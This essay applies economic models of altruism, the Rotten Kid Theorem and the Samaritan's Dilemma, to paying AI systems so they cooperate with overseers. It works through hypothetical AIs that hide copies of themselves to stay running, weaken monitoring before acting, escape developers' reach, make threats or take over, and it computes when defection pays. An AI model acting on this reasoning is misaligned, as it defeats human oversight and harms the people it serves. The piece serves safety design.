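The top of the fraction measures how much she loses by giving a little more, and the bottom measures how much the agent gains from it. Dijkstra's condition is that dPⱼ/dxᵢ = 0 for every pair of agents *i* and *j*, where xᵢ now stands for agent *i*'s action. The condition has to hold only at efficient outcomes, since any altruist's first best is efficient.

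The price may still change for other reasons. For example, a parent may find each extra hour of babysitting more tiring than the last, so the price of her child's payoff rises as she gives more. This does no harm as long as the children's actions can't affect the price. Because Bergstrom considered only gifts of money, his condition is a special case of this one.

Dijkstra connects his result to *potential games*, a class that Monderer and Shapley defined. In a potential game, a single function rises whenever any one player gains by switching to another action. When no agent can manipulate the prices, we can use them to convert every payoff into the altruist's units and add them up. The total depends only on the agents' actions, and each selfish agent does best by making it as large as possible. No such function exists for the overseer and the self-altering AI. The AI gains even though the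 total falls from 100 to 97.5 at the old price, or to 78 at the new one.

Dijkstra also corrects Bergstrom's claim that his payoff form was necessary only if "money is important enough", which means roughly that enough money can make up for anything. More precisely, there must be some set of actions under which each agent, given enough money, could reach any payoff available to it under any other actions.

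Dijkstra shows that this isn't an extra requirement, because money is always important enough when the theorem holds for every altruist and every budget. Suppose some other set of actions gave an agent a payoff that no amount of money could match under the current ones. If the current actions are efficient for some division of the money, the frontiers for the two sets of actions must cross somewhere, and the theorem fails when frontiers cross. This gives a quick way to rule out some AIs. If an AI cares so much about never being modified that no payment could make up for a modification, its payoff fails the condition.

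### Two ways to relax the condition

In *Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection*, Cornes and Silva (1999) found a case in which the theorem seems to work without transferable utility. Each child pays into a shared fund out of his own money, and the parent then redistributes the money the children have left. Each child cares only about his own spending and the total in the fund, so a contribution has the same effect whichever child makes it. A child who picks the best total for himself may therefore pick the best one for his siblings too.

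Chiappori and Werning (2002), in *Comment on “Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection”*, replied that this depends on every child contributing. As Dijkstra reports their result, there is in general no outcome in which every child does. The parent has one condition for the right total, and each child has its own condition. If the children's conditions agree, many different sets of contributions satisfy them, but if they conflict, the children cannot all be contributing.

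Suppose two children have 50 each. The first cares equally about his own spending and the fund, and the second puts 80% of the weight on his own spending. Each child's payoff is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, and the parent adds the payoffs together. Given how the parent will divide the remaining money, the first child wants 50 in the fund and the second wants 20. The parent wants 35. The first child pays in 50 and the second pays in nothing, so the fund ends up with 15 more than the parent wants. Faria and Silva (2017), in *Optimal Timing in Rotten Kid Families*, find the same pattern with two shared goods. The child with the strongest demand becomes the sole provider and acts as a "non-benevolent dictator". The theorem holds when the children have identical tastes.

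Copies of a single AI model contributing to a shared project might be similar enough for this exception to apply, but an AI and the people who oversee it probably aren't.

*The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (Gugl and Leroux, 2015) relaxes the condition in a more useful way. Transferable utility requires each extra unit of money to add as much to an agent's payoff as the last. Under *almost* transferable utility, each extra unit may add less, as when an agent's payoff is the square root of A(a)x + B(a). The frontiers are then curved, but they still don't cross.

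In return, Gugl and Leroux assume more about the altruist. She must treat the agents' payoffs as substitutes, which means that if one agent's payoff becomes more expensive and she is compensated enough to be as well off as before in her own judgment, she buys more of the others'. With this assumption and normal goods, the theorem holds if and only if utility is almost transferable. Agents may still be able to change the price of their payoffs, but they have no reason to do so in ways that hurt the altruist.

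An overseer who maximizes the product of payoffs meets this extra requirement, because maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms. In an earlier paper, Gugl and Leroux showed that under rules of this kind, all agents gain or lose together when the available resources or technology change if and only if utility is almost transferable. The problem in the 100-to-78 example therefore comes from what the AI can do to its own payoff, not from an odd choice of overseer.

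Demuynck and Potoms (2018), in *Weakening Transferable Utility*, go further, requiring only that frontiers never cross and that the parent's choice among outcomes satisfy a relatively mild assumption. Some such assumption is necessary, as the example of the overseer who added square roots shows. The weaker requirement adds only limited freedom, because when one agent's extra unit of money always costs the others exactly one unit, the broadest class of payoffs they find is the one Bergstrom had already described.

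### AIs that want autonomy or continued operation

The theorem depends partly on how an AI's desire for computing power combines with its other desires. Bergstrom remarks that some economists think utility is transferable whenever there is a divisible good that everybody wants. It would be easy to make the same mistake about AIs, since computing power is divisible and almost any AI could use more of it.

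Suppose an AI dislikes close supervision as much as losing 20 units of computing power, no matter how much computing power it has. This dislike belongs in the B term. The AI would accept supervision whenever the benefit to everyone exceeded 20 units, so it can care quite strongly about its working conditions without causing trouble.

Continued operation is likely to be different, because computing power may be useless to an AI that is no longer running. If so, the AI's payoff is its computing power multiplied by its chance of staying in operation. Suppose it expects a 60% chance and could raise this to 90% by hiding copies of itself, which would use up 22 of the 100 units to be divided. Each unit it receives would become 1.5 times as valuable to it, which is the case worked out above. The AI would hide the copies even if it were not hostile to people and did not value survival for its own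 sake.

Autonomy could cause a similar problem if an unsupervised AI can do more with the same resources. It can also cause a different problem. Forethought recommends that AIs place only a bounded value on resources. This needn't break the relaxed form of the theorem if resources are all the AI wants, or if the bound applies to everything it wants taken together. But suppose the bound applies only to resources, and the AI values its autonomy separately. The more resources it has, the less it values another unit, so the more it would need in exchange for its autonomy, until no amount would be enough. The training that makes a small offer enough to deter an AI from rebelling could thus leave people unable to offer enough for its autonomy.

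There are at least two ways to make a paid AI more likely to pass this check. One is to let only people decide whether the AI is upgraded, copied or supervised. Dijkstra's condition concerns what the agents control, so the AI could then want all of these things without being able to manipulate its price. This is only as reliable as people's control over the AI. Another is to pay the AI in a form that keeps its value if the AI stops running, such as a fund that would keep spending money on whatever the AI wanted to achieve. That wouldn't help with an AI whose goals required its own survival.

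### How to tell whether an AI's payoff is transferable

One test is to ask how much of a resource an AI would demand to accept some condition, then ask again after changing how much of that resource it already has. The table gives the extra computing power that three AIs would demand to accept supervision. For the first, supervision is as bad as losing 20 units. The second gets 1.5 times as much value from each unit when nobody supervises it. The third values *x* units at 100(1 − e^(−*x*/100)), the same bounded valuation as in the earlier table, and separately values its autonomy at 20.

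| Units the AI already has | Fixed dislike | Less payoff per unit | Limited value of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 78 |
| 200 | 20 | 100 | No amount is enough |

The first AI always asks for the same amount, as it should if supervision affects only the B term. The second asks for more as it gets richer, which suggests that supervision changes what each unit is worth to it. This would be harmless only if supervision changed the value of people's resources by the same factor, so the researchers would have to ask people the same question. The third AI's answers show that money is not important enough.

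Researchers can't use these choices to tell transferable utility from almost transferable utility, because both imply the same preferences between bundles of goods and conditions. To learn whether an AI's payoff has diminishing returns, they would need other evidence, such as its choices between gambles.

A second test comes from research on households. Bergstrom explains that when utility is transferable, moving income between family members doesn't change the family's total spending on each good. If an economist sees the totals change, she may be able to rule out that the family acts like a single decision-maker. Researchers could have people and an AI negotiate a plan for a joint project several times, with a different split of the proceeds each time. If both payoffs are transferable and the negotiations are efficient, the two sides should settle on the same plan every time. Chiappori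 and Gugl (2020) note that with transferable utility, frontiers also don't cross when prices or incomes change, so the researchers could repeat the test with more expensive computing power.

Both tests assume that the AI chooses as it would if the stakes were real. If it expects people to set its payoff according to its answers, it has a reason to exaggerate how much it dislikes supervision. It might also act out preferences that it learned from human writing but that have little effect on what it does elsewhere.

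Even with an honest AI, the tests are better at finding failures than at ruling them out. One pair of crossing frontiers shows that the theorem won't hold for every overseer. To show that it does hold, researchers would have to account for every action the AI could take, including ways of altering itself that it hasn't discovered yet.

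## Checking who acts last and who can commit

An AI could have the kind of payoff that Bergstrom's condition requires and still take advantage of people who rewarded it too early. Becker's parent gets her selfish child to behave well by deciding on her gift after he has acted. Hirshleifer (1977), in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism*, called this having the last word and illustrated its importance with *King Lear*.

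Dijkstra opens his paper with the exchange in which Lear tells Regan, "I gave you all", and she answers that it was about time. Lear has divided his kingdom between two of his daughters and plans to live with each in turn. Once they have the land, he has nothing left to give them, so they no longer have a reason to please him. They dismiss his knights and leave him outside in a storm.

The same problem arises in the family where the parent starts with 80 and the child with 20, if the parent gives the child her 30 in January. They then have 50 each. As before, the child takes the action that gains him 10 and costs her 15, so he ends with 60 and she ends with 35.

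A parent who foresaw this would give less. She knows that her child will take the action whatever she gives, so she plans for incomes of 65 and 30 and gives him 17.5 in advance. Each ends with 47.5. She avoids ending up poorer than her child, but both have 2.5 less than if she had waited. Giving in advance also discourages helping. The child who would work three hours in her business if the gift came afterward does no work if it comes first, and each ends with 50 instead of 54.5.

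The parent could act first and still get what she wants if she commits to a rule instead of a sum. In Dijkstra's model, the altruist can subsidize behavior that benefits others, such as chores. If she pays 25.5 up front and promises 6 for each hour of help, the child works three hours and each ends with 54.5, as before. But she has to know in advance that an hour of help is worth 6 to her and count the hours, while a parent who waits only needs to see what everyone has at the end.

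### When the helper should go first

Waiting can also be a mistake. Buchanan, in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), traced a range of social problems to a single source, modern people's compassion. People who expect help do less to help themselves, so a helper who waits to see how much they need will find that they need a lot.

The lazy child from Bergstrom's example, who needs leisure to enjoy his money, is in this position. When his parent gives last, she splits the family's money equally, so every 10 he earns reduces her gift by 5. He keeps everything he earns if she gives first.

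| | Hours worked | Gift | Money each ends with | Child's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent gives last | 2 | 30 | 50 | 500 |
| Parent gives first | 5.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 444 |

The parent gets her first best by going first. The child has more money but much less leisure, and would have preferred her to wait. In the 80/20 family, by contrast, both wanted her to wait.

The two families differ in whom the child's action affects. The lazy child's work changes only his own earnings and leisure, so once the gift is fixed, he bears all the costs and benefits of working. The child in the 80/20 family takes 15 from his parent, and once the gift is fixed, he has no reason to care. Dijkstra proves that an altruist who moves first gets her first best, whatever her altruistic objective, if and only if

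∂U₀/∂xᵢ + Σ Pⱼ ∂Uⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0

for every selfish agent *i*, where the sum runs over all the other selfish agents. The first term is the effect of a small change in *i*'s action on the altruist's own payoff. The second is its effect on the other agents, converted into the altruist's units at the price of each agent's payoff. At an efficient outcome, these side effects must cancel out. They don't all have to be zero, so a child whose extra hour of piano practice annoys his parent exactly as much as it pleases his sister would pass.

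The promise of 6 an hour works because each hour of help brings the parent 6 and costs her 6, so at the margin the child's choice no longer affects her.

Together with Dijkstra's condition for an altruist who moves last, this gives four cases:

| | Agent can't change the price of his payoff | Agent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **No net effect on others** | Either order works. *A child works for his own wages and dislikes work as much as losing some amount of money.* | The altruist should go first. *A child works for his own wages and needs leisure to enjoy money.* |
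| **Net effect on others** | The altruist should go last. *A child gives up income to help in his parent's business.* | Neither order works. *A child needs leisure to enjoy money, and his work earns money for his parent.* |

In the last case, the child doesn't work if the gift comes early and works two hours if it comes late, but his parent wants him to work a little over five. Paid AIs will mostly belong in the bottom row, because people care about an AI's actions mainly for their effects on people. So a fixed payment in advance would be a poor arrangement even if everyone trusted it. If the AI can also change its own price, paying late isn't enough either.

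Buchanan distinguished an active from a passive dilemma. As Dijkstra explains, a passive Samaritan's payoff depends only on what he gives, while an active one also wants the recipient to work. A fixed gift doesn't solve the active version, because the helper's payoff still depends on whether the recipient works. The helper would have to refuse help to people who won't work, and mean it. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, which adds altruism to the original model, concludes that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show this "strategic courage". This makes the two results hard to use together, because Becker's parent must be generous enough to always give something, and the same generosity makes it difficult for her to refuse.

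The best order can also depend on how much the altruist controls. Faria and Silva compare the two orders in families whose children contribute to two shared goods. If the children have identical tastes, letting them act first gives the parent her first best. If their tastes differ and she decides everything they consume, she should go first, and she gets her first best as long as they agree on how to trade one shared good for the other. But if the children have their own incomes and she can only move money between them, neither order gives her the first best. A developer who controls everything an AI uses is in a stronger position than one dealing with an AI that earns its own money.

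### When help comes later

So far, the child has acted only once. With two periods, he can also decide how much to leave for later.

Suppose a child earns 100 now and nothing later, and his parent will earn 100 later. Savings earn no interest. The child's utility is the logarithm of what he consumes now plus the logarithm of what he consumes later, so he would like to spread a given amount evenly over the two periods. Later, his parent will divide their combined money equally between them.

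If he saves *s*, he consumes 100 − *s* now and (100 + *s*)/2 later. He does best by saving nothing. *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Lagerlöf, 2002) describes future help as an implicit tax on savings. Here the tax is 50%, because each unit he saves reduces the gift he receives by half a unit.

| | Child saves | Consumes now | Gift later | Consumes later | Parent consumes |
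|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent decides later | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The same, if he saved anyway | 25 | 75 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Parent commits to a gift of 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 50 |

When his parent commits to giving 50, the tax disappears. The child saves 25 and consumes 75 in each period, which he prefers to consuming 100 and then 50. His parent gives the same amount as before.

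If her own utility is also logarithmic and she counts the child's as much as her own, she can do better still with a gift of 33.3. This is her first best, and everyone then consumes 66.7 in every period. But it requires her to commit to a *maximum* gift, while the gift of 50 only requires a *minimum*, which she can guarantee by, for example, putting the money beyond her own reach. With a gift of 50, a child who spent everything anyway would have as much as she did, and she wouldn't want to give him more. With a gift of 33.3, he would have half as much as she did, so she would want to give him more and would have to refuse him even though he was poor.

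A minimum transfer is enough if it is at least about 41.4. If it is lower, the child would do better to spend everything and wait for the parent to make up the difference. *Governmental Transfers and Altruistic Private Transfers* (Glazer and Kondo, 2012) credits Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman with the remedy of having the parent commit to a minimum transfer. Glazer and Kondo suggest that a parent might also want to cap her gift, but they say that an individual may find it hard to commit and that a government can do it for her through taxes and transfers.

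More altruism can make the parent worse off. Lagerlöf's model implies that in this example, the child saves 50 and asks for nothing if the parent gives his utility less than a third of the weight she gives her own. If the weight is slightly more than a third, he saves nothing and she gives him 25. He is equally happy either way at the threshold, so the small increase in her concern costs her 25 without making him better off.

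The child can be wasteful without being entirely selfish. In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) study two parties who may each care about the other, and find that one can still free ride on the other's concern. An AI that cared partly about people might therefore spend too much for the same reason.

### Why committing to a gift can be dangerous

Committing to her gift helps the parent in the two-period example but hurts the parent in the 80/20 family. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, combine both problems in one family. The child takes an action that affects everyone's income and decides how much to save. If the parent makes her gift in the second period, the child chooses the action that makes the family richest, as Becker predicted, but saves too little. Bruce and Waldman conclude, in a line that Lagerlöf quotes,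 that "rotten kids actually act rotten in at least one dimension".

Suppose the child who earns 100 now can also take an action that gains him 10 later and costs his parent 15. If she decides on her gift afterwards, he doesn't take it, because it would lower his share from 50 to 47.5, but he still saves nothing. If she has already committed to giving 50, he saves enough to consume 80 in each period, but he also takes the action, which leaves her with 35. Her commitment would have cost her nothing if saving were his only choice, but here it costs her 15.

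If she can commit to a rule, she can avoid this problem by promising to keep 50 for herself and give him everything else she has. His savings then no longer affect his gift, so he saves 25. He also refuses the harmful action, because it would gain him 10 but reduce his gift by 15. This arrangement is much like selling a firm to its manager and has the same drawback, since the child also bears any loss from a storm. She must also keep her promise when the gift is due, even though it will leave him with 75 and her with 50.

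An early gift can sometimes change the child's plans even without a promise. In *Blast from the past*, Barczyk and Kredler (2021) solve a two-period model in which the parent can give money in either period and cannot commit to anything. They find that the parent may give the child just enough early on to make him stop relying on her, a gift they call a *shot to autarky*.

Their logic works with the same utilities as before. Suppose the child has 235 now and nothing later, and the parent earns 100 in each period and cannot save. Without an early gift, the child consumes 167.5 now and saves 67.5. The parent later gives him 16.25, and each consumes 83.75. If she instead gives him 10 at the start, he has 245, and he does better by saving half and consuming 122.5 in each period without a later gift. She consumes 90 now and 100 later. Both prefer this to the outcome without the early gift. The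 gift makes him spend less now, although one would expect it to make him spend more.

It works because the game ends after the second period. In a longer game, the child could spend the 10 along with everything else and ask again, and an altruistic parent would find it hard to refuse. Barczyk and Kredler call this the *Prodigal-Son Dilemma*. A parent who expects it won't make the early gift.

### When the helper is less well informed

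A child who hides his gains can get more from his parent, as in the 80/20 family. But hidden information can also reduce the waste. In Lagerlöf's model, the recipient knows how much he will need later and the donor doesn't. Someone who expects to be poor has more reason to save, so the donor can take saving as a sign of need. This gives a recipient who wants to look needy a reason to save more.

In Lagerlöf's simplest example, a recipient is either rich or poor and can either save or squander his money. The donor would give nothing to anyone who saved, a large gift to a poor man who squandered, and a small gift to a rich man who squandered. If the donor knows the recipient is poor, he squanders and gets the large gift. If she can't tell, then in one equilibrium only a rich man squanders. A poor man who squandered would look rich and get only the small gift, so he saves. The poor man's payoff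 falls from 3 to 2, while the donor's rises from 2 to 4.

This remedy is fairly fragile. If the donor thinks the recipient is at least as likely to be poor as rich, there is another equilibrium in which poor and rich recipients both squander and get the large gift. In Lagerlöf's fuller model, the needier recipient always saves more than he would if the donor knew his situation, but he may save too much if the donor is very altruistic. The donor also has to see how much he saves, so the model is not an argument for letting an AI hide what it does.

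### An agent that makes threats

A parent who acts last can still lose control if her child can commit to a threat. Suppose the child in the 80/20 family can destroy 40 of his parent's income, and threatens to do so unless she leaves him with 60 instead of 50. If he carried out the threat, the family would have 60 left, and she would give each of them 30. If he can't commit to the threat, she can safely ignore it, because once she had refused, a rational child would leave her income alone and take 50 rather than 30.

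But if something guaranteed that he would carry out the threat, she would do better to pay, because she would keep 40 instead of 30. The child would in effect have the last word, because his response to her gift would come after it.

Bergstrom and Bergstrom study a case in which genes guarantee that a threat will be carried out. A ewe has one lamb this year and another next year. Nursing the first longer makes it more likely to survive but the second less likely. The ewe's genes do best if she weans the first lamb at the age that gives her the most surviving offspring. The lamb's genes do best with a later age, because its younger sibling shares only some of them. If the ewe stops earlier than the lamb's genes favor, the lamb bleats until a wolf comes and eats it. A rational lamb would never do this, but a lamb whose genes program it to bleat will, so a ewe may leave more offspring by giving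 in.

Evolution can eliminate the threat, because a lamb that exploits its mother may grow up to have lambs that exploit it. If sheep always inherit the genes for lamb behavior and maternal behavior together, only the mother's preferred age is stable. If sheep inherit these genes independently, and mutations affect one gene at a time, any age between the mother's choice and the lamb's can persist.

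In between, the result depends on how often reproduction separates the two genes. If it separates them 10% of the time, a pair of genes for obedient lambs and firm mothers can spread when weaning at the mother's preferred age produces at least about 11% more surviving offspring than weaning at the current age. If it separates them 2% of the time, an advantage of just over 2% is enough.

An AI may be more like the programmed lamb than the rational one. Training could leave it with a habit of retaliating even when that no longer helps it. The evolutionary check on lambs has no obvious counterpart here, since an AI doesn't normally go on to oversee AIs like itself. But developers can test an AI's responses before they depend on it and retrain it if it carries out threats, as long as it doesn't behave differently during the tests.

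### Keeping the last word over an AI

People who plan to adjust an AI's payments after seeing what it has done are assuming that they will act last. This is true only if they can see its actions, respond before it is too late, and still affect its payoff when they respond. In the 80/20 family, we can estimate how much each of these conditions matters.

The first thing to check is visibility. The child ends with 52.5 if he hides his gain, 47.5 if his parent discovers it and 50 if he does nothing. If he doesn't mind risk, he therefore refuses only when she is more likely than not to find out. An AI in his position would refuse at a 60% chance of discovery and go ahead at 40%, so it would gain from any easy way of weakening the monitoring before it acted.

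An agent could also weaken the monitoring without meaning to avoid detection. If it were told to make a slow system run faster, it might switch off the logs that its overseers rely on. If this cut the chance of discovery from 60% to 40%, the agent would now expect to gain from a harmful action that it would have refused before, whatever its reason for switching off the logs.

Speed matters in two ways. The first is how soon people adjust the payment. The harmful action gains the child 10 at once but loses him 12.5 in gifts. If the gifts come a year later, he refuses only if he values a unit next year at more than 0.8 of a unit today. A patient AI could wait a long time for its payment without becoming less cooperative. The second is how soon people can stop the AI from doing more damage or moving out of their reach, and they may have very little time to do so.

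Suppose a developer can stop an agent within 30 seconds of ordering a halt. If a monitor takes ten minutes to notice a problem and a person takes five more to decide what to do, the agent may run for fifteen and a half minutes after the problem began. At ten commands a second, it would issue about 9,000 commands before anyone gave the order and up to 300 more before it stopped. If the agent has weakened the monitoring, the order may never come.

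Whether people can still affect an AI's payoff depends on what it has already done. The theorem holds even if the damage is irreversible. The parent would never get her 15 back, but the child still refuses because she can cut her gift to him. But if the AI first copies itself to computers that people don't control, or moves money where they can't reach it, it may no longer need anything from them. Everything they gave it before then becomes an early gift, like Lear's. Developers can make this harder during training by cutting off the AI's internet access, but they can't do that for a deployed agent that needs the internet for its work.

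Being able to stop an AI is therefore useful mainly because it lets people decide on the payment later. In Becker's model, the parent never has to stop her child. A halt system also depends on the AI not resisting it. The off-switch game, which models this problem, is discussed later along with altruistic AIs.

### An AI that uses up its budget

The two-period problem can arise even if the AI doesn't escape or deceive anyone. Suppose an AI agent gets 100 units of computing power for the first half of a project, and its overseer has another 100 to divide later between the agent and other users. She will count what the agent has left and divide her 100 units so that both sides end up with the same amount. If the agent values computing power in each half as the child values consumption, it uses all 100 units in the first half and gets 50 for the second. If it had saved 25, she would have given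 it only 37.5.

Lindbeck and Weibull connect this kind of waste to what the economist János Kornai called a *soft budget constraint*, the position of an organization that can overspend because someone will cover the difference. The overseer can harden the constraint by reserving 50 units for the second half and letting the agent keep whatever it saves. The agent would then use 75 units in each half, without making anyone else worse off. Announcing that she will provide no more computing power is less reliable. If the project matters to her, she will probably provide more anyway, and an agent that has learned this from earlier projects will overspend.

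The waste gets worse with several agents. Glazer and Kondo show that when two recipients depend on one donor, each also has a reason to become poorer than the other, because the donor will give more to whoever has less. They call the result a race to the bottom. If two agents start with 100 units each and the overseer later divides her 100 so that both agents and the other users have equal amounts, each agent keeps only a third of what it saves. Both therefore spend all 100 units in the first half and have 33.3 for the second. If she had reserved 33.3 for each agent and refused to move it between them, each would have used 66.7 units in each half, and the other users would have had just as much.

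Reserving the computing power guarantees the agent a budget, so it has less to lose by doing harm, as Bruce and Waldman's family example showed. To counter this, the overseer could fix the budget for the work in advance and give a separate reward at the end that depends on how people have fared, regardless of how much the agent has left. The agent would have to value that reward and believe it would arrive, and the overseer would have to keep it large enough to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by causing harm.

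## Checking whether people can keep paying the AI

How large such a reward has to be depends on what the AI could get without people's help. An AI that seized everything people own would break the positive transfer condition of Becker's theorem, because people would have nothing left to give and the prospect of losing their gifts couldn't deter it. The deterrent weakens well before that point, because an AI with more money of its own has less to lose if the gifts stop.

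### When the AI has its own income

Suppose people and an AI have 100 between them, and people want to share it equally, as Becker's parent does. The AI can again take an action that gives it 10 more and leaves people with 15 less.

| AI's own income | Gift if it refrains | AI ends with | Gift if it takes the action | AI ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| 35 | 15 | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
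| 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 70 |

The AI stops cooperating once its own income passes 40, even though people are still giving it almost 10 at that point. Equal sharing is generous, and if people wanted the AI to have only a tenth of the total, it would take the action as soon as it had any income of its own.

The gift also has to be something the AI wants. Forethought suggests offering money and computing power, which help with almost any goal, and asking the AI what else it would accept. It advises against offering "points" that developers control, because an AI might come to want points and still want something else that it could get only by taking over.

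An AI that tried to take over and failed, though, could lose its pay. Most proposals to pay AIs rely on this risk, which makes them bargains rather than versions of Becker's household.

### Promising compensation

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* (Davidson, 2023) proposed two kinds of payment. If an AI could have helped other AIs take over and didn't, people would give it a huge amount of whatever it wanted, but only after they had solved alignment and become much richer. If an AI admitted that it wanted to disempower people, they would pay it almost immediately in a form it couldn't use for a takeover, for example by letting it run in a secure environment or spending money on a cause it cared about.

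People can see an AI admit that it is misaligned when it happens, but they would check other kinds of cooperation years later, with much better tools. Developers can reward cooperation in training only if they can detect it at the time, so Davidson doesn't rely on training rewards alone. Rewarding admissions in training would also teach AIs to say they were misaligned whether or not they were.

In Davidson's model, an AI cooperates if

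value of compensation × chance that people win > (value of takeover − value of compensation) × chance that its defection makes people lose

Here "people win" means that they win even if this AI works against them. Suppose the AI values a takeover at 1,000 and the compensation at 100. If there is a 75% chance that people would win anyway and a 5% chance that the AI's defection would make the takeover succeed, the AI expects to gain 75 by cooperating (75% of 100) and 45 by defecting (5% of the 900 difference), so it cooperates. If the chances are 70% and 10%, the expected gains are 70 and 90, so it defects. A fairly small payment can therefore be enough for an AI that has little influence on the outcome, even if it values every unit of resources equally.

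Copies of the AI could undo this advantage. If ten copies reason alike and each expects the others to do as it does, each may act as if it were choosing for all ten. Davidson suggests making AIs' decisions less correlated. He also suggests giving successive generations different initial goals, so that an older AI gains less if a newer one takes over. He doesn't expect compensation to replace alignment, which he guesses is 100 to 1,000 times more important.

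### Giving AIs property and contracts

An AI could also earn its payments by trading with people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs should have the basic legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies do.

Under current law, an AI belongs to its developer. An AI whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth less to the developer than a replacement that overlaps by 80%, so the developer has a reason to retrain it or shut it down. The AI then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to expect that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with penalties adds little deterrence, since it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be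 shut down wouldn't solve the problem either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs only at people's expense.

A contract can make both sides better off. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Salib and Goldstein expect peace to come from many small trades rather than from a single contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, because if that promise were broken, nobody would be left to sue. Courts can enforce the small trades, which give both sides future gains to protect. Once an AI owns something, courts can also punish it by taking some of its property.

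How much protection this offers depends on how patient the AI is and on its chance of winning an attack, now or later. Suppose trade earns an AI 10 a year, and it values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today. The trade is then worth 100 to it in total. If it values every unit equally, attacking now with a 20% chance of seizing 1,000 is worth 200, so it would rather attack. An AI that valued next year's unit at 0.96 would value the trade at 250 and would rather keep trading than attack now. But an AI can also trade first and attack later. If the less patient AI expects its chance of success to reach 60% in five years, trading until then and attacking afterwards is worth about 395, more than either attacking now or trading forever. People would therefore learn very little from its five years of honest trading about whether it would attack later.

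Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which could resist people but only at some risk. They accept that an AI strong enough to be sure of winning may need nothing from people. They also argue that people could remain useful for a long time through comparative advantage, because an AI's time may become so valuable that it gains by leaving some tasks to people, even if it could do them better itself. This is a good reason for an AI to trade with people instead of ignoring them, but a weaker reason not to rob them. If a person's work is worth 5 a day to the AI, and the land and energy that support that person would bring it 20, trade alone won't keep the person safe.

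### What a deal would cost

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of seizing 1,000 units of resources and gets nothing if it fails. People offer it a guaranteed 100 units to cooperate. An AI that values every unit equally rebels, because rebelling gets it 200 units on average. An AI whose payoff is the square root of its resources cooperates, because its expected payoff is 0.2 × √1,000, or about 6.3, if it rebels and √100, or 10, if it cooperates. It would accept any offer above 40 units.

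This difference affects whether people gain from a deal. If the 1,000 belongs to people and they pay nothing, they keep 800 on average. Paying off the AI that values every unit equally costs 200 and also leaves them with 800, so they gain only if they dislike risk or a fight would destroy something. Paying off the square-root AI could leave them with almost 960.

The next table shows roughly how much people must offer as the AI's alternative improves, assuming the AI is sure they will pay. The last column uses the bounded valuation 100(1 − e^(−*x*/100)) from the earlier examples.

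| AI's alternative | Equal value for every unit | Square root | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 22 |
| 50% chance of 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 69 |
| 90% chance of 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 230 |
| Certainty of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% chance of 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 22 |

Caution reduces how much people must pay an AI only while a takeover might fail, because no AI that wants more resources will accept less than it could certainly get on its own.

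The square-root AI rejects the 20% chance of 1,000, but it would rebel for the same chance of any prize above 2,500. Savings can also make it willing to rebel for the original prize of 1,000. Suppose it has already banked one payment of 100, which it would keep even if a rebellion failed. Cooperating again would give it a payoff of √200, or 14.1, while rebelling would give it 0.2 × √1,100 + 0.8 × √100, or 14.6.

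### Training AIs to settle for less

The bounded valuation that Forethought recommends avoids both problems. Its technical name is *constant absolute risk aversion*. If *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, its payoff is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α sets how cautious the AI is. The bound stops a huge prize from making up for a low chance of winning it. Savings reduce the value of further pay and the value of a takeover by the same factor, so the AI doesn't become bolder as it gets richer.

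Suppose the AI thinks a takeover would succeed with probability *p* and people would pay it with probability *q*. If failure and non-payment both leave it with nothing, it cooperates when the payment exceeds

−(1/α) ln(1 − p/q)

With α = 0.01, *p* = 50% and *q* = 51%, this gives the $394 mentioned earlier. Raising *q* to 90% lowers it to about $81. If *q* is no higher than *p*, no payment is enough. The AI's confidence that people will pay therefore matters more than how much they offer. This also protects people against rival bidders. An AI that thinks people have a 51% chance of paying it $394 will turn down an outsider who offers the whole universe, if it thinks the outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying.

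If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying tens or even thousands of times more, partly in case people misjudge how cautious the AI is. An AI with an α 10,000 times smaller would need about $1,000 a day, which people could still afford if its work were valuable enough.

Small payments could also get the AI to do work that reduces its own chance of taking over. Suppose a piece of safety research would cut that chance from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that people would have to promise almost 2% of the universe to a risk-neutral AI, one that values every unit of resources equally, while the cautious AI would do the research for $1.99.

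Developers could try to make an AI cautious in this way by describing the caution in the document that sets out how it should behave, by training it on examples of cautious choices, or by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. Forethought also proposes two methods that use real payments. In *resource lottery training*, the AI chooses between gambles such as a sure $4 and an even chance of $10. Developers train it towards the cautious choice, then run the gamble and let it spend the winnings, within safety limits. In *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*, they attach payments to ordinary training tasks so that the AI's payoff from money rises in step with its reward. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 0.9 and α is 0.01, a reward of 0.5 could pay $69 and a reward of 0.9 could pay $230.

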